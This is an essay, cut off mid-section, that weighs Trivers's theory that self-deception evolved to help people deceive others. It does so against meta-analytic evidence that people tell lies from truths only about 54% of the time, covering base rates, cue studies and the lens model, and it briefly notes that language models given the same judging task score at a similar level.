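# Weak human lie detection and the theory that self-deception evolved to deceive others

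## The theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others

People deceive themselves when they search for, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief they would like to hold. For example, they overrate their own abilities, forget their own bad conduct and find good reasons for what they already wanted to do. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection had favoured self-deception because it helps people deceive others, since someone who believes a falsehood does not show the signs that give a liar away. The proposal assumes that people can catch liars by such signs. Psychologists have tested this ability many times and found that people correctly tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

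It is not obvious why natural selection would favour self-deception. Selection spreads traits that increase the number of surviving offspring an organism and its relatives have, and accurate knowledge of food, danger and rivals should do that. In *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2011), Trivers described a contradiction at the centre of mental life. Human senses provide a detailed and largely accurate picture of the world, but the mind distorts it before it reaches consciousness. An animal that lived alone could hardly gain from this, since it could be killed by a predator it had convinced itself was absent.

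Psychologists often explain self-deception by saying that it makes people feel better. Trivers thought there was a little truth in this, but that it left the main question unanswered. Even if happier people survive and reproduce more, it doesn't explain why selection would regulate their mood in a way as harmful as having them act on falsehoods. He looked instead for a benefit in how people deal with each other.

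### One sentence, three sellers

The following example will help define a few terms the argument needs. Alice, Ben and Carla each sell a used car with a failing gearbox, and each tells the buyer that the gearbox is fine.

Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla are each selling a car with the same fault, and each tells the buyer that the car runs well. Alice has noticed the fault for months. She is telling a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead, and she is a conscious liar because she knows the truth. Ben has noticed the fault too, but he blamed cold weather, postponed the service at which a mechanic would have looked at it, and now remembers the car as trouble-free. He is sincere, because he believes what he says, but he has deceived himself. Carla had her car serviced last week, and the mechanic missed the fault. She is wrong but honest, which here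 means sincere without having bent one's beliefs to suit one's aims.

All three buyers hear the same words and lose the same amount of money. Trivers's theory tries to explain why someone would be like Ben rather than like Alice.

### From 1976 to 2011

Trivers had the idea in 1972, while working on conflicts of interest between parents and offspring, and first published it in a few lines of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that animals deceive each other when they benefit from it, so selection favours animals that can detect deception. This in turn favours deceivers who are unaware of some facts and some of their own motives, because awareness tends to show in small signs. Trivers concluded that it was naive to think selection always favours nervous systems that form more accurate images of the world.

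The theory describes an arms race between deception and detection. An animal can gain by deceiving others, but it has a reason to deceive itself only if they might detect the deception.

In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers supplied what the foreword had not, a model of how a mind might deceive itself to deceive others. The mind stores both a true and a false version of the same matter, and tends to keep the truth unconscious and the falsehood conscious. Other people see the conscious mind first, through what a person says and does, and discover what is in the unconscious later, if at all. On this view, the conscious mind is partly "a social front, maintained to deceive others". A mind organised for its owner's benefit would presumably keep the truth conscious, where the owner could use it, and the falsehood unconscious. Trivers thought the reversal of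 this arrangement was the fact that most needed explaining.

His central case was a person in the middle of deceiving someone. A listener who cares about the matter can watch the speaker's eyes, listen to the voice and, if close enough, feel for sweat on the palms. A speaker who does not know he is deceiving anyone is not under the stress that produces these signs.

Trivers expected the same arrangement in four other situations. One was his own thieving. For at least forty years he had pocketed pens, lighters and chalk without noticing, and he once took a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them. If someone challenged him, his surprise would be real. Another was self-promotion, as when 94% of professors in a survey placed themselves in the top half of their profession. The other two were the self-serving theories people hold about their marriages, jobs and societies, such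 as each spouse's belief that they are the long-suffering altruist in the marriage, and the false stories people tell themselves about their own intentions. A listener's skill at reading faces matters less in these cases than in the central one. A professor who overrates himself is hard to contradict mainly because nobody has a ready measure of how good professors are, and a thief needs to look surprised only after someone has noticed that the pen is missing.

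The experiment that Trivers treated as the classic demonstration of self-deception also shows a difficulty in the model. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979) had people listen to recorded voices and say which were their own, while measuring the skin's electrical response, which rises more at one's own voice than at a stranger's. Some people denied their own voice, and others claimed voices that were not theirs. In both groups, the skin response distinguished the voices correctly when the spoken answer was wrong. The errors also followed motive. People whom the experimenters had made to feel bad about themselves began to deny their own voices, and people made to feel better began to claim other people's.

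That is decent evidence that someone can register a truth and sincerely report the opposite. But the skin still reacted to the truth, which suggests that hiding a truth from oneself does not remove every sign of deception. Sweating palms were on Trivers's own list of such signs. He left the question open and suggested that researchers combine the study of self-deception with lie-detector research to find out when self-deception makes a person harder to catch, whether by machine or by eye.

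Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) gave the fullest statement of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, published alongside commentaries by other researchers. The article drew heavily on research into biased thinking from social psychology, von Hippel's field. In this version, self-deception does not require the mind to keep a hidden copy of the truth. A person can stop looking for evidence while what they have found is still welcome, read unwelcome evidence more sceptically, or remember selectively. Any of these can produce a false belief without the person ever having stored the true one. Trivers also wrote in his book that if the mind acts quickly enough, "no version of the truth need be stored".

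Von Hippel and Trivers partly kept the idea of a divided mind. To explain how one self can be both deceiver and deceived, they appealed to splits between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled mental processes. They also listed other benefits of self-deception, including lower mental effort and milder punishment if caught. Still, the biased gathering of evidence is more useful to the theory, because it eases the difficulty with the skin response. Ben never let the mechanic look, so his palms have at most a suspicion of a broken gearbox to react to.

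### Whether a self-deceiver lies

Some commentators thought the proposal was confused. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who has long studied lie detection, objected in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011) that "people who believe their own stories are not lying". The philosopher Ellen Fridland made the same point in another commentary. If they are right, it makes no sense to say that self-deception turns people into effective liars, because it stops them from lying.

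Von Hippel and Trivers answered that the deceit lies in how the person gathered the evidence. Ben could have had the gearbox examined, but he avoided the one person who would have told him the truth, and the buyer is misled as a result. If Ben had received a mechanic's report and hidden it from the buyer, anyone would call that deception. Instead, he made sure that neither of them received such a report.

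The objection is correct that Ben does not lie, because he believes what he says. But it is much weaker against the evolutionary claim. Biologists speak of deception even where there is no belief or intention. Stick insects, for example, deceive predators by their shape. In this sense Ben deceives his buyer. Trivers warned in the book that anyone who counts only outright lies as deception will miss the much larger class of unconscious deceptions. Selection depends on whether the buyer overpays and whether the seller suffers for it, and calling Ben a liar would change neither outcome. The theory survives if its defenders describe self-deception as a substitute for lying rather than a way of lying well.

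The older philosophical objection is that self-deception is impossible, because the same person would have to both know something and not know it. Trivers avoided this objection by identifying the self with the conscious mind, so that the unconscious can hold information the self lacks. The 2011 account has less need of this distinction, because Ben needs only a slight suspicion that the news might be bad to stay away from the mechanic.

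But this makes it harder for researchers to tell self-deception from ordinary error. A careless seller who never thought about the gearbox would also believe it was fine. Ben differs from that seller because his wish for a good price influenced what he looked at and remembered. A false belief alone doesn't show this influence, so an experimenter has to change the motive and see whether the search for evidence changes with it.

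### The argument in five premises

With the vocabulary settled, the theory comes down to this:

1. Deceiving others often pays.
2. Conscious lying leaves cues, meaning features of speech, voice, face or movement that might differ between lies and truths.
3. Other people read those cues well enough to impose a cost on liars.
4. Believing the falsehood removes the cues.
5. The gain from escaping detection exceeds the cost of holding a false belief.

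If all five hold, and people differ genetically in how readily they deceive themselves, selection should favour people who come to believe some of the falsehoods they tell others.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Deception is common among living things. Some viruses change their coats to escape an immune system, and some male fish spend their adult lives posing as females to fertilise eggs in another male's territory. To support the second premise, Trivers pointed to nervousness, the side effects of trying to control oneself and, above all, the mental effort of keeping a false story straight.

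The fourth premise is more doubtful than it looks. It is nearly true by definition for any cue that arises from knowing that one is lying, but nervousness can have other causes. Trivers himself observed that people under suspicion in criminal investigations may be nervous whether or not they lie. Carla may well redden when a buyer frowns at her gearbox, and Ben may too. Self-deception can at best make a deceiver look like an honest person under the same suspicion, who will not always look innocent.

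The fifth premise compares the advantage of being believed with the damage that a false belief does everywhere else, which can be very large. Trivers and Huey Newton, the Black Panther leader, studied the cockpit conversation from Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed after take-off with ice and snow on its wings. During the take-off run, while there was still time to stop, the co-pilot repeatedly pointed out instrument readings that did not fit. The pilot spoke once, to explain the readings away. Trivers thought the pilot's casual way with facts had perhaps served him well in many smaller situations. He also conceded that disasters studied in retrospect were suggestive but not yet scientific evidence. That seems right, because an analyst who knows how the flight ended will find denial in the transcript more easily.

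If false beliefs are this harmful, self-deception should stop well short of fantasy, and there is some evidence that it does. In an experiment that Trivers described, researchers blended photographs of people's faces with attractive or unattractive ones and timed how quickly people found their own face among those of eleven strangers. They found a version made 20% more attractive in 1.86 seconds, their real face in 2.08 and a version made 20% less attractive in 2.16. When shown a range of versions, they picked the one improved by 20% as the most like them. Trivers read this as a compromise, because a 30% improvement would be implausible and a 10% improvement would waste some of the advantage. The result fits the fifth premise, but it would fit equally well if people simply enjoy thinking well of themselves and are limited by knowing what they look like, so it cannot show that people flatter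 themselves in order to deceive others.

The argument needs the third premise to get from lying to self-deception, and the research on lie detection is evidence against that premise. If buyers cannot tell Alice from Carla by watching and listening to them, Alice loses nothing by knowing the truth. She can still use it to decide how low a price to accept, head off certain questions, and avoid buying the same model again. Ben has given up these advantages by deceiving himself, and has gained nothing from it.

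Believing a falsehood protects a seller only against cue-based detection, in which the buyer judges from the seller's manner or words whether the seller believes it. It does not protect against fact-based detection, in which the buyer checks the claim against documents, witnesses, physical traces or later events. Having the car inspected, for example, exposes Alice's false claim and Ben's alike. The premise therefore requires listeners to detect lies from a speaker's manner or words often enough for liars to suffer, though it does not specify how often.

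The first sentence of von Hippel and Trivers's summary says that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid "the cues to conscious deception that might reveal deceptive intent". Avoiding these cues is useful only if other people notice them. Trivers's book offered little direct evidence that they do. He admitted that the rate at which people detect lies in everyday life is hard to measure, and cited interviews in which Americans believed that others had caught 20% of their lies and may have caught another 20%. Those figures are the liars' own guesses, and they do not separate lies that a listener saw through from lies that were discovered later in some other way. Vrij's other objection was that von Hippel and Trivers maintain that people are quite good lie detectors but give no evidence for it, and that the available research contradicts them.

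## How accurately people tell lies from truths

In most of the studies Vrij had in mind, researchers have some people lie and others tell the truth, and record what they say. They then play the recordings to judges who have never met the speakers and ask which statements are lies. Since the researchers know who lied, they can count how often the judges are right.

Most of the lies studied concern small matters. In *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), for example, a speaker described a picture either truthfully or falsely. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) reused statements from earlier studies in which people gave true or false opinions of their friends, or denied in an interview that they had cheated. A few researchers have studied more serious lies, told by murderers or by people to their lovers.

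*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is the standard summary of this work. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, and it draws on 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished. In these studies, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, who each made one statement of about 52 seconds. Most judges were students, and most could both see and hear the speaker. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

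Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speakers, had received training or instructions on catching liars, or could use an aid such as a polygraph. In the studies they kept, the judges also had no way to check what they heard. These studies therefore measure how well untrained people detect a stranger's lies from cues alone, which is close to the situation Trivers described, where a listener watches the eyes and listens to the voice.

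### The average and the spread

Bond and DePaulo found that judges were right 54% of the time on average, correctly classifying 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

The result is very stable for social psychology. Of the 292 groups whose judges gave a simple verdict of lie or truth, more than three quarters scored above 50%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The middle half scored between 50% and 58%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but such extreme results came from groups that made few judgments, where luck matters most. In the study with the most judgments (10,304), judges were right 54.3% of the time. After allowing for chance differences between samples of judges, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true results of different studies had a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

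Bond and DePaulo also wrote that researchers who dislike the conclusion that people can barely detect lies tend to correct some feature of the usual method, run a new study and announce that their result is the valid one. Accuracy in these studies is sometimes higher than average and sometimes not. Some results reach about 70%, but only with a small number of statements, or among a subset of the judges or tests. Bond and DePaulo thought random variation was the most likely explanation for them. That seems reasonable for the studies they had, although people might still do much better in some situation nobody had yet tested.

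### How much of the disbelief is due to lying

The judges took 47% of the lies to be lies, but they also took 39% of the truths to be lies. Most of the disbelief that liars met therefore had nothing to do with their lying, so the risk of being caught deters lying less than a true 47% risk would.

Suppose that Alice, who knows her gearbox is failing, and Carla, who believes hers is fine, each tell a hundred buyers that the gearbox is fine. If the buyers judge as these people did, 47 would think Alice was lying, and 39 would think Carla was. If Ben, who has deceived himself, comes across exactly as Carla does, his self-deception gains him the trust of only eight more buyers than Alice. This difference is the detection gap, meaning how much more likely a conscious liar is to be caught than a self-deceiver making the same false claim. Trivers's third and fourth premises are about this gap, and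 neither the 54% nor the 47% measures it directly.

Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability to tell lies from truths from a general readiness to suspect people. They suppose that each statement gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, stronger or weaker, and that the judge says "lie" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Lies and truths each produce a bell curve of impressions. The judge's discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

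d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. It gives −0.08 for 47% and −0.28 for 39%, so d′ is 0.20. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and obtained a similar mean of 0.24 and median of 0.22. With a d′ of 0.20, the two curves overlap by 92%. A judge who heard one lie and one truth and had to say which was which would be right about 56% of the time.

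For comparison, *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports an average d′ of 0.77 in a game where players could notice that an opponent's reports were improbable, but players still caught only 36% of the lies. They separated lies from truths better than people who have only behaviour to judge because they could also consider the odds. Players who made more use of surprising reports did better.

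A judge can catch more liars by trusting people less, but will also disbelieve more truthful people. At a d′ of 0.20, someone suspicious enough to recognise 60% of lies would also call 52% of truths lies. In the meta-analysis, groups of judges who recognised more lies tended to misjudge more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the differences between studies on these scores came largely from how suspicious the judges were, and much less from how well they could tell lies from truths.

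The judges called about 57% of statements true when only half were, a tendency known as truth bias. Bond and DePaulo suggested that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because that implies the speaker is a liar, which is a serious accusation. They added that speakers contribute to the bias, since nearly all of them are trying to look honest. Truth bias is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where people aren't asked to judge each statement they hear.

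### Why the effect can count as respectable

Although people in their data did barely better than chance, Bond and DePaulo did not regard the ability to tell lies from truths as negligible. They expressed it as a standardised mean difference, d, of about 0.40, which was larger than about 60% of 474 effects that social psychologists had studied.

d and d′ differ because they are measured in different units. The unit of d′ is how much single statements vary in apparent honesty. The unit of d is how much judges' scores vary, and each score is an average over several statements, which evens out a lot of the variation. A judge in a typical study hears eight truths and eight lies. If judges call 61% of truths true and 53% of lies true, chance alone will give their individual percentages a standard deviation of about 17 points. The gap of 8 points divided by 17 is a little under 0.5, which is close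 to the published figure. If each judge heard a hundred truths and a hundred lies, the standard deviation would fall to about 5 points and d would rise to about 1.6, even though the judges would be no better at detecting lies.

An effect of 0.40 is good evidence that judges pick up something real, but it is much less useful for estimating the danger to a liar, who usually faces one listener judging one statement. The gap between 47% and 39% is a better guide to that danger.

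Bond and DePaulo's analysis also settled an older disagreement. Earlier reviews that counted correct verdicts had found accuracy of about 57%, while reviews of studies in which judges rated honesty on a scale had reported effect sizes between 0.86 and 1.14, which would make people strong lie detectors. The reviews of rating studies were small; one covered 16 studies and another only seven. Bond and DePaulo found an average effect size of about 0.35 across 107 groups of judges who used rating scales, so most of the apparent advantage of ratings over verdicts disappeared when they included more studies.

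### When most statements are true

Experimenters make half the statements lies so that guessing is easy to recognise. In everyday life, according to Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. The base rate of lies, the share of statements in a given setting that are lies, is therefore usually well below half.

This changes the meaning of 54%, which is an average of two quite different numbers. Levine calls the difference between them the veracity effect: people judge truths more accurately than lies because they lean towards believing. The communication researcher Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for what happens at other base rates:

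overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If one statement in ten is a lie, overall accuracy on the 2006 figures rises to about 60% (0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1), but most accusations of lying are wrong. In a thousand such statements, judges would correctly identify 47 of the 100 lies and mistake 351 of the 900 true statements for lies. Only 47 of their 398 accusations, or about 12%, would be right. A listener who punished everyone he took for a liar would punish more than seven honest people for each actual liar.

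The table applies the same rates to other settings.

| Lies among all statements | Judgments that are correct | Statements called lies that are lies | Correct judgments if the judge believes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 20% | 58% | 23% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 2% | 61% | 2% | 98% |

In every row, a verdict of "lie" should make a listener only slightly more suspicious, because it multiplies the odds that the speaker lied by about 1.2 (47 divided by 39). Where one statement in ten is a lie, it raises the probability from 10% to 12%. In all but the first row, the judges would have been right more often if they had believed everyone. Lying may well be more common in used-car sales, but even where half the sellers lie, a buyer's impression of dishonesty is only a little better than a guess.

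Experiments support the formula. Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, with an average correlation of 0.61. The formula assumes that people are no more suspicious where lies are common. Bond and DePaulo doubted this because listeners have some idea of where others tend to lie, and liars who can choose would lie where people are most trusting.

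*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed the 2006 data using truth-default theory, Levine's account of communication, in which people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. It focused on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of testing people on equal numbers of lies and truths, as almost all the studies did. That even split is a good reason not to quote 54% as people's accuracy in daily life. But it does not answer the objection to the third premise, because d′ does not depend on the base rate of lies. Accuracy rises when lies are rare only because listeners hear fewer of the statements they judge badly.

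### What the judges could see and hear

Judges were more accurate when they could hear the speaker, which matters for Trivers's picture of the watchful listener. Those who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, practically the same as guessing. Those who only heard the speaker were right 53% of the time, and those who both saw and heard the speaker were right 54%.

Bond and DePaulo compared presentation formats directly and found that judges did clearly worse with silent video than with sound, and worse than with a written transcript. Adding video to the sound made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the recording with a transcript. Judges who saw only the speaker's face or only the body had essentially no ability to detect lies. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) found no significant effect of presentation format on how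 well people told truths from lies.

Whatever small ability people have to detect lies therefore seems to depend mainly on what the speaker says. Watching the speaker's eyes, as Trivers's listener does, helps little or not at all, at least between strangers over less than a minute. Participants in these studies could not feel the speaker's palms, but listeners rarely can.

DePaulo had proposed that trying harder to get away with a lie makes people worse at lying. In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation experimentally, judges told lies from truths somewhat better when speakers were motivated, but the effect was small by the standards of the field (d = 0.17). Across the whole literature, however, judges were about equally accurate, at 53.4% for unmotivated speakers and 53.9% for motivated ones. The experiments are better evidence about cause, because studies with and without motivated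 speakers differ in many other ways. Even so, the effect they found is too small to turn poor detection into good detection.

Motivation also made both honest and dishonest speakers seem less truthful. Judges called 57% of statements true when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 53% when they had one. In silent video, the figure fell from 54% to 47%. Motivation did not change how truthful people sounded. Bond and DePaulo thought that people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, and that anyone who is afraid of being disbelieved starts to look that way. This strengthens the doubt about the fourth premise, that believing a falsehood removes the cues, because Ben wants the sale as much as Alice does.

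A few other conditions shifted accuracy slightly. Judges did better when speakers had no time to prepare, and when they had seen the same speaker before (56% accuracy, against 52% when they had not). The effect of having seen the speaker before may be relevant to people who live in small groups and know each other well. In direct comparisons, people who talked with the speaker told lies from truths about as well as onlookers did, but they were more inclined to think the speaker honest.

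### Good judges and professionals

A low average accuracy could hide a minority of people who are very good at catching liars. If so, a liar would risk meeting one of them, and selection might still favour self-deception as protection against them.

Individual scores in these experiments vary a great deal, but they would even if all the judges were equally able. If all 41 judges in a typical study had a true accuracy of 54%, about three of them would get at least 12 of the 16 statements right by luck, and researchers could mistake those three for experts.

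*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) removed this kind of luck from the results of 247 samples of judges and found that people differ very little in accuracy. The best scores were no higher than chance would produce if all judges were equally able. People differed more in bias, meaning how readily they believed others. Some liars were easier to catch than others, and some speakers seemed credible whether or not they were lying. The outcome of a judgment depended more on how credible the liar was than on who was judging. Levine thinks a few very poor liars, who usually give themselves away, may account for most of the amount by which people beat guessing.

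This means that a liar's risk of being caught depends much more on how transparent he is than on who is listening. Under the theory, the need for self-deception might then vary widely between people. Someone who lies convincingly would gain almost nothing from it, whereas a transparent liar could gain a lot if believing the falsehood made him look honest.

Bond and DePaulo had data on 2,842 people who deal with liars for a living, including police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, auditors and job interviewers. In 19 studies where professionals and lay people judged the same statements, the professionals were no better at telling lies from truths, and the small difference between the groups favoured the lay people.

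Across all studies, professionals were correct slightly more often than lay people (54.5% against 53.3%), but most of this advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Professionals were also more sceptical, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for lay people. Years of being lied to seem to make people expect lies without making them better at recognising them, perhaps because they rarely learn of their mistakes. For example, a customs officer who lets a smuggler through will usually never find out.

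### Whether the estimate has moved

The 2025 reanalysis used the 2006 data, so it could not show whether newer experiments produce different results. No later meta-analysis of human judges appears to have replaced the 54% figure. Recent individual studies give little reason to revise it, though they are small and vary in method.

*Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* reports that participants were right in 52.3% of 394 judgments and called 67% of the statements true. Non-autistic participants were right 57.5% of the time and autistic participants 47.3%, but each of these two figures has a margin of error of about seven points because it is based on about two hundred judgments.

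The highest recent result comes from *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, published in 2024, in which native Arabic speakers judged interviews with people from their own culture. They recognised 79% of the truths and 47% of the lies, or 63% of the statements overall. This is well above the usual average, but it rests on 217 judgments, and some of the participants had received directions about cues, which would have excluded them from the 2006 analysis. They were better than the judges in that analysis only at recognising truths, not lies. This is still useful, because doubting fewer honest speakers widened the gap between how often they doubted liars and how often they doubted honest speakers.

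Researchers have also given the task to language models, with similar results. Markowitz and Levine had four models judge 700 statements by people, with and without access to published work on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them. The choice of theory greatly changed how often the models called statements true, but hardly changed their accuracy. They called 32% of statements true with material on the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that someone could check, and 88% with material on truth-default theory. The models had only text, but human judges do about as well from transcripts as from recordings, so the comparison is fair.

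Machines have sometimes scored higher. Markowitz and Levine mention a study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on statements from real trials, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Results from natural settings need care because researchers often have to infer who lied. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated classifiers, found that in about a quarter of the reports it covered, researchers had inferred this from plausible or unreliable criteria. It also estimated that accuracy may be overstated by 5.7 percentage points when nobody can verify which statements are lies.

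People do not seem to know how poorly they detect lies. In *High confidence, low accuracy*, 221 adults aged 18 to 36 and 109 aged 55 to 91 performed at around chance level, and both groups had overestimated how well they would do. They also relied more on nonverbal than on verbal cues, even though judges have done worst with silent video. This may help explain why the third premise seems so plausible. Most people remember occasions when they thought someone was lying, but seldom find out how many of those speakers were telling the truth.

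## Why lies are hard to see in behaviour

People might be bad at catching liars because they look for the wrong cues, or because liars show very few. Either would produce an accuracy of about 54%, but the two explanations have different consequences for Trivers's theory. If usable cues exist and most people miss them, natural selection could favour people who read them better, and lying would become risky again. If liars show hardly any cues, even an ideal observer would catch few of them, and self-deception would have few cues to hide.

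### The cues the theory relies on

Trivers expected strangers to catch liars by their nervousness, their attempts at self-control and their mental effort. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes some of his reasons. Liars have reason to be nervous because a listener who catches them may punish or even attack them. Their attempts to suppress the nervousness can also show, for example by making them seem rehearsed. A fourth kind of cue is a departure from personal habits, which a listener who knows the person can notice even if the same behaviour would mean nothing in anyone else.

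In their meta-analysis *Cues to deception* (2003), the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between lies and truths. On average, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, told less compelling stories and made a worse impression. Many behaviours had no clear link with lying, or only a weak one.

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the results for cues studied at least ten times. The table shows some of them, grouped by the kind of cue they most resemble. The grouping is loose, since a higher voice, for example, could come from nervousness, control or effort. In the table, d is the difference between lies and truths in standard deviations, and a plus sign means people showed more of the behaviour when lying.

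| Kind of cue | Behaviour | Studies | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness | Seeming nervous | 16 | +0.27 |
| Nervousness | Higher voice | 21 | +0.21 |
| Nervousness | Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 |
| Nervousness | Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Control | Gestures that illustrate speech | 16 | −0.14 |
| Control | Foot and leg movements | 28 | −0.09 |
| Control | Hand movements | 29 | 0.00 |
| Mental effort | Number of details | 24 | −0.30 |
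| Mental effort | Delay before answering | 32 | +0.02 |
| Mental effort | Silent pauses | 15 | +0.01 |

None of these differences would help a listener much. Suppose a buyer meets one lying and one honest seller, and accuses whichever looks more nervous. If liars look more nervous by a d of 0.27, the buyer would be right about 58% of the time. Accusing the one who makes less eye contact would be no better than chance.

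Trivers put most weight on mental effort, but liars hardly differ from truthful speakers in its obvious signs, such as how long they take to answer and how often they pause. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reanalysed DePaulo's data and found that liars do look as if they are thinking harder, but that result comes from only eight speakers. The best-supported cue in the table is that lies contain fewer details. Mental effort may explain this, but liars may also leave out details because someone could check them.

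The evidence that liars deliberately control their movements is also weak. Liars gesture slightly less as they talk, which would be consistent with holding still on purpose, but their hands move as much as those of people telling the truth. Vrij's review *Nonverbal communication and deception* describes the known nonverbal cues as "faint and unreliable".

DePaulo's meta-analysis averaged results across people, which can hide personal habits. If Alice, the conscious liar among the car sellers, talks faster when she lies and another liar talks more slowly, the two changes can cancel out in the average. A friend of Alice's could still use her speed as a cue. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against general signs of lying, but it provides little evidence about signs specific to one person.

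### How the lens model separates weak cues from weak readers

Cues to lying are weak, but people might also use them badly. To find out, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people make judgments from uncertain evidence, such as when a doctor estimates from symptoms whether a patient has cancer.

One cue in the model is the number of details in a statement. The cue's validity is its correlation with lying, which is −.20 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one, so lies contain somewhat fewer details than truths. Its utilisation is its correlation with the judges' suspicion, which is −.37, so judges tend to disbelieve statements with few details. Judges are right about the cue's direction, but they rely on it more than its validity justifies.

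Speakers show many cues at once, so the full model combines them. It uses three correlations:

- R(lying) is how well the best weighted combination of cues predicts whether the speaker is lying.
- R(judgment) is how well a combination of the same cues predicts whether judges think the speaker is lying.
- G is how closely the two sets of predictions agree.

If the judges detect nothing about lying beyond the cues that researchers measured, then

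accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgment) × G

where accuracy is the correlation between what judges believe and what is true. When liars give off weak cues, R(lying) is low. When judges use the wrong cues, G is low. R(judgment) falls if judges apply their own rules inconsistently or respond to something nobody measured.

Hartwig and Bond applied the model in four meta-analyses. In the first, they used 153 samples of speakers to examine which of 66 cues make people seem dishonest. Judges most distrusted speakers who seemed incompetent (r = .59) or ambivalent (r = .49). Eye contact had only a weak effect (r = −.15), although the sign of lying people named most often concerned the eyes in 51 of 58 countries surveyed. People evidently do not know what makes them suspicious, so their own reports are a poor way to find out whether they use the right cues.

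In the second meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond compared each cue's effect on judges with its link to lying. Across 57 cues, the two correlated at .59. Judges overreacted to the cues, since the average cue was almost three times as strongly related to their suspicions as to lying (.25 against .09). But Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges demonstrably interpreted in the wrong direction.

Because those comparisons drew on different studies of different speakers, the third meta-analysis used 25 samples in which researchers had measured both links on the same people. The match was even closer, at .72. Judges were also more accurate in the samples where their suspicions followed the valid cues more closely.

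The fourth supplied the numbers for the formula. Several cues together predicted lying with a correlation of .36, and predicted the judges' suspicions with a correlation of .63. Accuracy in the 2006 meta-analysis, expressed in the same form, was .21. Dividing that by the other two figures gives a G of .93:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Hartwig and Bond concluded that weak cues limit accuracy far more than a bad choice of cues does. Research on other kinds of judgment supports this. In 249 such studies, cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of .80, and judges reached an accuracy of .56. The agreement between cues and judgments was .80, which is lower than for lies. People seem to choose cues to lying at least as well as they choose cues to other things, but the cues to lying are much weaker.

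The G value of .93 is uncertain because no study measured it. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from averages across different sets of studies, assuming that judges pick up nothing outside the measured cues. If judges pick up a little more, as they do in other subjects, G falls to between .73 and .86. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if G were .73, judges who matched their suspicions perfectly to the valid cues would raise their accuracy only from .21 to about .27.

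People can still misread behaviour in particular settings. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had people play a game in which they could lie at will, and coded more than 1,100 of their utterances for 19 possible cues to lying. Listeners reacted within a few hundred milliseconds to the signs people commonly associate with lying, but speakers showed those signs more often when they were telling the truth. One explanation is that liars know which signs listeners expect and suppress them. If so, these liars consciously hid the signs that self-deception is supposed to hide.

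Teaching people the right cues makes them only slightly better at detecting lies, which suggests that ignorance of those cues isn't the main trouble. Levine reviewed three meta-analyses of such training and put the gain at four or five percentage points. Trained people recognised more lies but were no better at recognising truths, so some of the gain is probably just suspicion. In a 2005 experiment, Levine and colleagues taught some people cues that did distinguish the lies in the recordings they were about to watch. These people were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people with no training and 56% for people trained on useless cues, so most of the benefit seems to have come from paying attention or trying harder.

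### What an ideal reader could get from many cues

The best case for stronger cues comes from Hartwig and Bond themselves. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), they tested how well statistical equations, rather than human judges, could separate lies from truths. They collected 144 samples, totalling 26,866 statements, in which researchers had measured at least two cues, and usually several. To avoid inflated results, they left out analyses that had selected their cues by seeing which ones worked.

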